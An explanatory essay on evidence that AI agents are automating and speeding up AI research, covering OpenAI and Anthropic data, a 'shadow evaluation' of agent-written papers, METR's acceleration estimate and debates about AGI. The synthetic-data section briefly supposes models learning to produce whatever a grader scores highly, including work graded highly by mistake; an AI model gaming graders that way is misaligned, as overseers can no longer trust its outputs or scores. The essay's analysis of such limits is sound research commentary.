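OpenAI then sorted the agents' tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce) into six kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating. All six grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs have since grown notably. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

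Planning will always account for a small share of tokens, because choosing a project takes a few sentences and carrying it out takes thousands of lines of code. Agents could therefore influence many decisions even if few of their tokens go to planning. OpenAI's account of who sets priorities is better evidence that people still make most of the decisions.

Agents have taken over some work that people used to do for one another. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where posts rose to make up for the drop.

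The agents still need a lot of steering. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers set them, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and grouped the rest by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Some interventions may have been small hints, so the agents might have succeeded without them. Still, these tasks would take a person a day or less, and the research intern is supposed to handle some that would take several days.

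In July, OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers shape how a model behaves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's abilities and risks does not mention this contribution.

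### Tasks with a clear score

AI does best when a person has already defined success. Anthropic gives each new model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

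The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers will already have removed much of the waste from a large company's real training code, so the 52x result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute number. The comparison between models is more useful because every model starts with the same code.

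According to Kirgis and colleagues, agents have also beaten expert humans at speeding up the training of models about as capable as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and at improving an automated system for running experiments. In each case, a program could check whether a change helped, so the agents could try many changes and keep the ones that worked.

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that came much closer to real research. A team of Claude agents did alignment research, meaning research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

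Anthropic measured success as the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model scored 80% after training on correct answers, the human researchers' methods would bring the strong model to 64.6% and the agents' methods would bring it to 79.4%.

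This is a large difference, and the agents did more than write code. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, so the agents always had a number to improve. The agents also had many more hours than two people could work in a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so what the agents found may work mainly in the setting where they were trying to raise the score.

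Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. Nobody knew the cause in advance, but the fix was easy to check because the jobs would stop crashing if it worked. Researchers have no such test when they decide whether a question is worth six months of work.

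### Sending AI's papers to peer review

One way to test AI on research that has no obvious score is to have it write a paper and send the paper to human reviewers. The best-known attempt is the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Sakana's researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, where the reviewers did not know who had written them. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL 2025 conference, although people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

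One success out of three at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference, is a modest result. Peer review is also quite random. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. A company can also generate many papers at little cost, submit them, and announce only the ones that get in. This is less of a concern for Sakana's result because the number of submissions is known.

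### The shadow evaluation

Kirgis and colleagues designed a stricter test, called a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question from a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade what the agent wrote. The agent could not have found the paper's answer online or learned it in training, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, the TabPFN paper, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and its question was how to detect when the data has changed in character. The original authors wrote the questions for the agents and gave no hints about promising approaches.

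The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 in credits for the model, more credits for GPUs, its own computer and full access to the web. It could delegate work to other agents and get feedback from several AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents originally had five days, but the researchers gave them a sixth day after they handed in drafts that their own reviewers still rated "Weak Reject". The researchers also fixed a software fault and asked for more readable drafts, but gave no help specific to either question.

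The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave the personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing very hard to follow. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

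Both agents started well, with ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried another, though it had more than 100 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had failed to build could not exist. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents rush in pilot runs, so they barred them from writing for the first 48 hours, but another agent could lift the ban if it judged the exploration sufficient.

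The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human graders later considered most serious. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints about equal weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both papers were over the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference could have rejected them without review.

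The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question from Kirgis and colleagues about what they expected thought the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. But the only technical obstacle the agents failed to overcome was a fault in the software running them. The agents did not hide bad results, and they dropped their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them. The graders also found a few minor results interesting.

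Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the problem lay with Claude or the software around it. This agent had nearly all the same weaknesses, though it managed its budget differently. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for its most promising approach. It did find and use a real dataset whose data had changed over time or between settings, whereas the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

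These results call for caution, partly because two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. They are co-authors of the study, and one member of its core team is an author of the TabPFN paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. So that others can check the results, Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and, for the personas question, the agent's paper and logs.

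A more basic limitation is that no person attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors took months, and a good researcher with less than a week might also have written a paper that NeurIPS would reject. The low scores therefore don't show that the agents were worse than people working under the same limits. The agents' behavior is more convincing evidence that they were, because a competent researcher with 100 hours left and a string of bad reviews would probably have tried something else.

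### Is AI's research judgement improving?

Anthropic has tested judgement more directly, using real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken the work in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models everything up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

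The test used only moments when Anthropic's researchers had made a poor choice, so it doesn't show that Claude now has better judgement than they do. When Anthropic ran it on 127 moments when the researchers had made a good choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. How often Claude would beat the researchers in ordinary work depends on how often they choose poorly. Claude would win about 42% of the time if half of their choices were poor, and about 24% if a tenth were.

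The improvement from 51% to 64% is still some evidence that Claude's judgement is getting better, but only its short-range judgement, because each question covered only the next step in an investigation that a person had already chosen. The agents in the shadow evaluation had to notice that a whole project was failing, and they did badly at that.

### How strong is the evidence?

There is strong evidence that AI can do most of the engineering in AI research. Kirgis and colleagues had reason to expect less, but their agents did nearly all of the engineering without help. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making Claude look capable, says Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue still has large gaps. I put more weight on these two admissions than on either group's main claims.

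The evidence for weak research taste (skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and when to abandon one) is more limited. It includes two failed papers, one rerun, and what the companies say about who makes their decisions. The shadow evaluation also used weaker models than the companies' best. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and Anthropic had deliberately limited what a related model, Fable 5, could do in frontier AI research. The researchers plan to test newer models. A weakness in open-ended research may also matter less than it seems if, as Anthropic argues, most progress comes from small improvements that are easy to measure.

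The most recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation. By then, Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models, some of which had finished training that autumn. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

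This agrees with the shadow evaluation and covers much more capable models in real use. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

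## Has AI's work made AI progress faster?

AI's work has probably sped up progress, at least at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. The estimate is very uncertain, and public data on the whole industry show a smaller change. Progress may only double even at a company where AI writes most of the code, because a process can still speed up only a little even if a faster worker takes over most of it.

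### Why a large share of the work can bring a small speed-up

In the 1960s the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program runs when engineers speed up only part of it. His formula, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any process whose steps have to wait for one another:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the project's time spent on work that the improvement affects, and k is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose coding takes 40% of a research project's time and AI makes it 10 times faster. The coding now takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the project takes 64% as long as before and runs about 1.6 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the other 60% would remain, so the project could run at most about 1.7 times faster.

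| Share of project time affected | That share becomes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

As AI does more of the work, the speed-up grows slowly at first, then very quickly as AI's share approaches 100%. A modest speed-up today is therefore weak evidence that it will stay modest. It could rise steeply if AI learns to do the last few slow tasks, or stay where it is if those tasks prove too hard to automate.

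The formula assumes that people keep doing the same project in the same way, but they often don't. A researcher who can get code written in almost no time might run 20 quick experiments instead of spending a week choosing one. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used similar reasoning to ask what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer implies. A reader spelled out the argument in the discussion of his post. If half of engineers' time goes on work other than coding, and every result needs a fixed mix of coding and other work, then cutting coding time to zero can at most double the number of results. Nobody would then need more than twice as much code, so engineers who merge eight times as much must be writing a lot of code that adds little, or using quickly written code to replace other kinds of work. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

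Amdahl's law can also make the gain look too large because it leaves out the supply of chips. Researchers who write experiments 10 times faster will have to wait to run them if the company has no more computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Chan and colleagues point out that extra workers may also duplicate each other's efforts, or that the most valuable research may be hard to divide among them.

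### Developers do more, but how much more gets finished?

The best-known experiment on AI and programming tested an earlier generation of tools. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to work through 246 tasks and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

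METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives results from a follow-up trial. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. Many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helped most, and the true speed-up was probably larger.

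Larger studies count what developers produce. One, by He and colleagues, found that 802 developers submitted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, at 2.09 times their baseline rate. But a pull request may be useful, trivial or a fix for an earlier one. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

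At the top of that range, developers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra work may have made each release better. But Amdahl's law would also predict this gap if people still took as long as before to test, review and decide what to build. Neither study measured AI research, and a laboratory that can use extra code to run experiments may benefit more from it than a company selling an app.

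Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Anthropic says that in a March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. By October, users of the strongest internal model put the figure at around 12 times on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

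Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls. The developers in the 2025 trial got even the direction of the effect wrong, which is another reason for doubt. Even if individuals work much faster, the company may not speed up as much. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of Anthropic's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company would move only about twice as fast overall.

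### What the public index shows

To tell whether AI itself is improving faster, researchers need a measure of the finished models. The most widely used is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the index combines 37 benchmarks into a single score, and that the best score has been rising by about 14 to 16 points a year. Epoch believes the best score began rising at this faster rate in early 2024. The public scores show no clear further acceleration in 2026.

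In early 2024, AI wrote very little of the code at the leading companies, and Anthropic did not release Claude Code until February 2025. Something other than AI must therefore have caused most of that acceleration. When AI started writing most of the code, the public trend stayed about the same.

AI could be speeding up research even if the index rises at a steady rate, because better research is only one of the things that raise the score. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that implies a gain of about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. On those figures, larger training runs add roughly 10 points a year and better algorithms roughly 7. The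 total of 17 is close to the index's actual yearly rise.

If AI's work doubled the speed of algorithmic progress while training runs kept growing as before, the index would gain about 24 points a year, only 1.4 times the old rate. To double the index's overall rate, AI would have to make algorithmic progress more than three times as fast. These figures are rough, partly because estimates of algorithmic progress range from three to ten times a year and companies have published little about their training runs since 2024. On these figures, though, AI could make research much faster without changing the slope of the public chart by much.

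The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably claim that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

### Anthropic changes its answer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, so the company has a formal reason to measure its own pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met if two conditions hold. First, Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase is plausibly due to AI automating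 the research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

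In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The safety document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, Mowshowitz reports, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Amodei called progress "drastically faster". That could be consistent with Anthropic's findings, since a company that completes 18 months of its old progress in a year might well call the change drastic. But he attached no number or starting date to the phrase, so it adds little to the measurements. He was also arguing that month for the whole industry to slow down.

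Anthropic's position had changed by 10 November, when it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the research is going and the second is about a single model. The announcement therefore means only that Anthropic expected a doubling, not that it had observed one.

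Some outsiders think the company was late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed it by early November.

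Anthropic has reasons both to understate and to overstate its progress. It planned to have stronger protection against theft of its models, and full monitoring of its internal AI work, in place by the time it crossed the threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Crossing early would therefore have been inconvenient. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like fast progress. Because of these competing incentives, an outside check is better evidence than either of its statements.

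### METR's estimate

METR made that check between 12 August and 29 October. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of the company's models for the work.

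The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR compared the trend in Anthropic's scores before October 2025 with the trend in the year since. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

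The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of its apparent acceleration an error. Or other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress.

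METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement in models' general usefulness because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI research assistants are likely to be especially good at raising scores on such tasks. Infobae reports that growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal growth look like an acceleration.

The later period includes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished between July and October 2026, and METR says its figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku document because it includes them. Including them is sensible, because these are the models Anthropic's researchers use. But if a chart dated older models by their release and these three by the end of their training, the recent slope would look steeper than it was.

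People who had expected a small effect took the finding seriously. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Their earlier doubts make the finding somewhat more credible, but the public can't check what persuaded METR because of Anthropic's redactions.

### Was AI the cause?

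Even a perfectly measured acceleration would not show that AI had caused it, because the companies were increasing their other inputs at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Either increase could produce better models without help from AI.

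Steady growth in staff and chips explains steady progress better than it explains faster progress, though. If a company triples its computing power every year and its models improve by 15 points every year, another tripling should bring another 15 points. For the rate to reach 28 points, some input must have started growing faster, or a new one must have appeared. In the spring of 2026, Todd suggested that one striking result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that companies could not sustain. METR looked for such an increase at Anthropic and is confident that it did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computing power, but its training compute was not growing any faster than before.

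That leaves hiring, new data and research breakthroughs. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, these factors are ruled out as the main cause today because they might have started the acceleration but can't explain how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that AI's contribution had been growing.

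The argument from duration is weaker than it sounds. The public index sped up in early 2024 and has stayed on the faster trend for more than two years, although AI did little of the research for much of that time. So causes other than AI can produce a lasting acceleration. METR may have better evidence for its 80% in the redacted parts of its report.

AI's own effect would also be smaller than the headline doubling. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI's work makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times if the overall acceleration is 1.3 times, and 2.1 times if it is 3 times.

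The distinction between AI's contribution and that of computing power is partly artificial, because AI systems that do research run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If those agents speed up research, OpenAI could credit either the models or the chips, since the speedup requires both models good enough to use and enough chips to run many copies of them.

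Higher spending may also explain some of the acceleration in AI progress. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. The part of the acceleration that comes from spending could fade if investors provided less money.

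### Naam's objection

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam made the best-known case against a large effect in September, before METR published its report. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects it to progress very rapidly compared with nearly any other technology. But he thinks this feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

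Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's figures on how its agents perform on real research tasks. According to Noahpinion, he reads them as showing that AI can automate only short chunks of the research process, and he saw no sign that overall progress had sped up. The writer Theo Jaffee drew a similar conclusion from the same data, noting that AI had not fully automated even the smaller tasks. This fits how often people had to step in during OpenAI's longer tasks.

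METR's report challenges Naam's second point most directly, because it includes models he could not have known about. It weakens his first point less. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. An agent that needs a hint every few hours is far from able to replace a researcher, but it can still save that researcher days of work. OpenAI's task data are therefore good evidence against full automation but much weaker evidence against acceleration.

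Noah Smith, who runs Noahpinion and published Naam's essay, is wary of relying too heavily on METR. He points out that it used Anthropic's internal index instead of the better-known public one, along with data that nobody else can see, so readers have to guess how much of the result to believe. METR also studied only one company, so Naam could still be right that AI had not yet made OpenAI's progress any faster.

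## Could AI research be automated before AGI, and would that produce AGI?

AI could probably take over most AI research before it meets OpenAI's test for AGI, which is outperforming people at most paid work. Taking over all AI research looks harder, because the last few tasks may require something close to general ability. It is much less certain that the automated research would then produce AGI. AI research is unusually easy to automate because it is digital and its results are often quick to check, and a lot of other work has neither advantage.

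The first-step view is right only if a system short of AGI can automate AI research and that research then produces AGI. If only a general system can do the research, AGI comes before the automation or at the same time. If a narrower system can do the research but only improves at that work, AGI has to be developed another way.

### Why companies would start with their own work

Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate AI research before most other work. The research is digital and often measurable, and a company that automates it gains a major advantage over its competitors. The companies also have better data on their own workflows than on anyone else's. To train a model to do an accountant's job, a company has to buy or collect records of accountants at work, but it can save its own researchers' code, messages and failed experiments.

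Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, puts more weight on competition. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), he argues that every serious AI company is trying to automate one job, AI research, and that other abilities matter mainly for attracting investment or revenue until faster research starts to bring diminishing returns. Companies therefore take any easy gain in automating research as soon as they find it, so he expects this automation to advance fairly steadily. Other jobs, such as teaching or writing novels, would be automated later and more abruptly. He predicts that for a year or two, publicly available models will perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research, because the best staff will be working on abilities that speed research up.

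So far, 2026 has mostly fitted this prediction. By August, Claude was doing large parts of more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development, while in September GPT-6 Astra scored only 41% on a test of business workflows. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic's includes work that people directed closely. Paleka's exception for money is also large, because a company that spends billions on chips has to sell something, and most customers want help with their own jobs rather than with AI research.

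Paleka thinks some parts of a researcher's job are easier to automate than others. Turning instructions into code, fixing small faults in experiments, checking for bugs and watching for odd results take up much of a researcher's time. A company can generate many examples of these tasks with known answers. Because people do them at a keyboard, it can also record its researchers and train a model to imitate them. Training a model to have good ideas is harder, because it may take a long time to find out whether an idea was good, which leaves few examples to learn from. Paleka concludes that companies can speed up their research a lot without building an autonomous researcher. This fits METR's finding that Anthropic sped up while its staff still used AI mainly as an assistant.

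Judgement about ideas may be easier to train than he suggests. Chan and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed. A large company could train a model on the records of its own past experiments. But ranking ideas people have proposed is easier than coming up with one. The agents in the shadow evaluation also kept pursuing their ideas despite plenty of evidence that the ideas were failing.

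### How much general ability does the job need?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and soon surpassing people at everything else. In an online debate about it, one critic objected that making a better model involves much more than the work people associate with a PhD in machine learning. Staff also have to maintain the systems that run the training, hire people to produce data, test for safety, design products, comply with the law, and obtain chips and electricity. Judging the quality of training data for legal work takes some knowledge of law, and the same goes for medicine or fiction.

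By this reasoning, a system that could replace the whole staff would need to know something about nearly every field its successors were supposed to master, so it would already be AGI or close to it. If the system had gaps, the company would have to wait for people to fill them, and by Amdahl's law those waits could limit the speed of the whole process.

A defender of the scenario replied that human researchers don't have to be great writers to make a model better at creative writing. The history of AI supports this, since the people who built AlphaGo could not have beaten the champions it defeated. The defender thought specialist knowledge that a system couldn't quickly pick up on the job would almost never matter, except perhaps for getting data from human experts.

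But the same defender thought that an AI better than the best human researchers would probably have to match people at most underlying mental abilities, including learning from a few examples. Such a system could quickly learn most other jobs. The two sides disagreed about specialist knowledge, but both described a fully automated researcher that was general or nearly general. If they are right, full automation and AGI would arrive at about the same time.

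The first-step view could still be right despite this, because it requires AI to do most of the research, not all of it. People could keep choosing projects, buying data and negotiating for electricity while AI did the rest. This would be slower than full automation, but the AI wouldn't need to be general, because people would supply the abilities it lacked.

It is less clear that AI research would be automated before AGI under Google DeepMind's definition, which requires only median human performance at most cognitive tasks. AI research involves reading, writing, planning, arithmetic and using a computer. A system that could do most of that research would fall short of AGI only if it had serious weaknesses in work that research rarely involves, such as teaching children or calming an angry customer. This is plausible because AI's abilities are so uneven.

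### Would ordinary jobs go first?

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, argue that AI will take over a large share of more routine jobs before it can do everything that research requires. They reject the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". Of the 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, including just one of the five most important. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classed many as requiring physical presence or complex use of a computer.

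They also argue that companies would earn more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating research and development. They estimate that research and development accounted for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research and development. They expect AI progress to come mainly from larger computers.

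Erdil and Barnett's evidence about tasks is better for science as a whole than for AI research. Medical scientists handle toxic materials and prepare tissue samples, but AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Erdil and Barnett could reply that AI research still requires long projects and coordination with other people. The shadow evaluation supports them on long projects. But many office jobs have the same requirements, so this is a weak reason to expect office work to be automated before AI research.

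There are also economic reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. AI researchers earn a lot, so replacing them can save money even while the replacement is expensive to run. Mistakes also matter less in research than in many jobs, because one good idea can make up for many failed ones, whereas a surgeon has to succeed nearly every time. Few laws require a human to do AI research.

Even if ordinary work is worth more overall, AI companies might automate their own research first, at a loss, in the hope of better models later. The economic argument is more relevant to whether automating research would produce AGI. If sales to ordinary businesses pay for the chips, and chips produce most of the progress, AI could do most of the research before AGI without making AGI arrive much earlier.

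### How automated research might make AI more general

Suppose AI does most of the research at a leading company but can't yet learn an unfamiliar office job by working alongside colleagues for a few weeks. Its research could help AI gain that ability in several ways.

AI systems could make the training code more efficient, so that a company could test more ideas on the same chips and keep the changes that improved its models. A small version of this already exists. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training script, measures the result, and keeps or discards the change. But experiments improve only what the company measures, so even a thousand experiments that reduce errors in code won't reveal that the model gives bad advice to new parents.

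AI could also produce training data. Chan and colleagues warn that after 2028 the internet will probably not supply new data fast enough to keep AI improving even at today's pace. Synthetic data, which models generate, might make up the difference. In mathematics and coding, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from which attempts succeeded. No program can check a lesson plan or a letter of condolence in the same way. Another model could grade them, but the first model would then learn to produce whatever received high grades, including work graded highly by mistake.

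Training environments apply this kind of practice to other work. An environment is a simulated task with a way of scoring the result, such as a mock accounts department with books to reconcile. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, reports that at Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, one engineer spends a week on each to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. At that rate, 10,000 environments would take one engineer almost 200 years. Many AI systems working in parallel could build them much sooner. Fixing failures one at a time might therefore work for AI even though it is too slow for people, if the AI could tell good environments from bad ones.

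The most ambitious possibility is that automated research finds a better method of learning. AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job when Cotra discussed the problem at the start of 2026. A model that could learn as people do wouldn't need a separate training environment for every occupation, so one discovery could replace thousands of small improvements. But automated research is currently strongest at the improvements that would broaden AI least. Current agents do badly at open-ended problems with no agreed score, and finding a new learning method is one of them.

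### Can AI learn ordinary work inside a data centre?

Tom Reed's essay makes the fullest case for doubting that automating AI research would quickly produce superintelligence across all domains. He accepts that companies may fully automate AI research, but argues that models become good at what they practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let them practise most of what people do.

Coding is an exception because programmers leave behind the code itself. In most other occupations, people leave behind descriptions and advice but no record of each step they took. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. His example is Dominion, a board game that Claude can write about persuasively but doesn't play very well. He argues that models that learned more from each example would not solve this, because the right kind of example doesn't exist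 for most tasks.

Reed also doubts that companies can simulate the missing experience. An AI researcher that doesn't understand real negotiations can't tell whether a simulated one is realistic. He points out that even in coding, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that passed automatic grading on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. He also argues, in the spirit of the economist Friedrich Hayek, that people reveal what they want by making choices in a market, so some of the information a business needs doesn't exist until it has customers.

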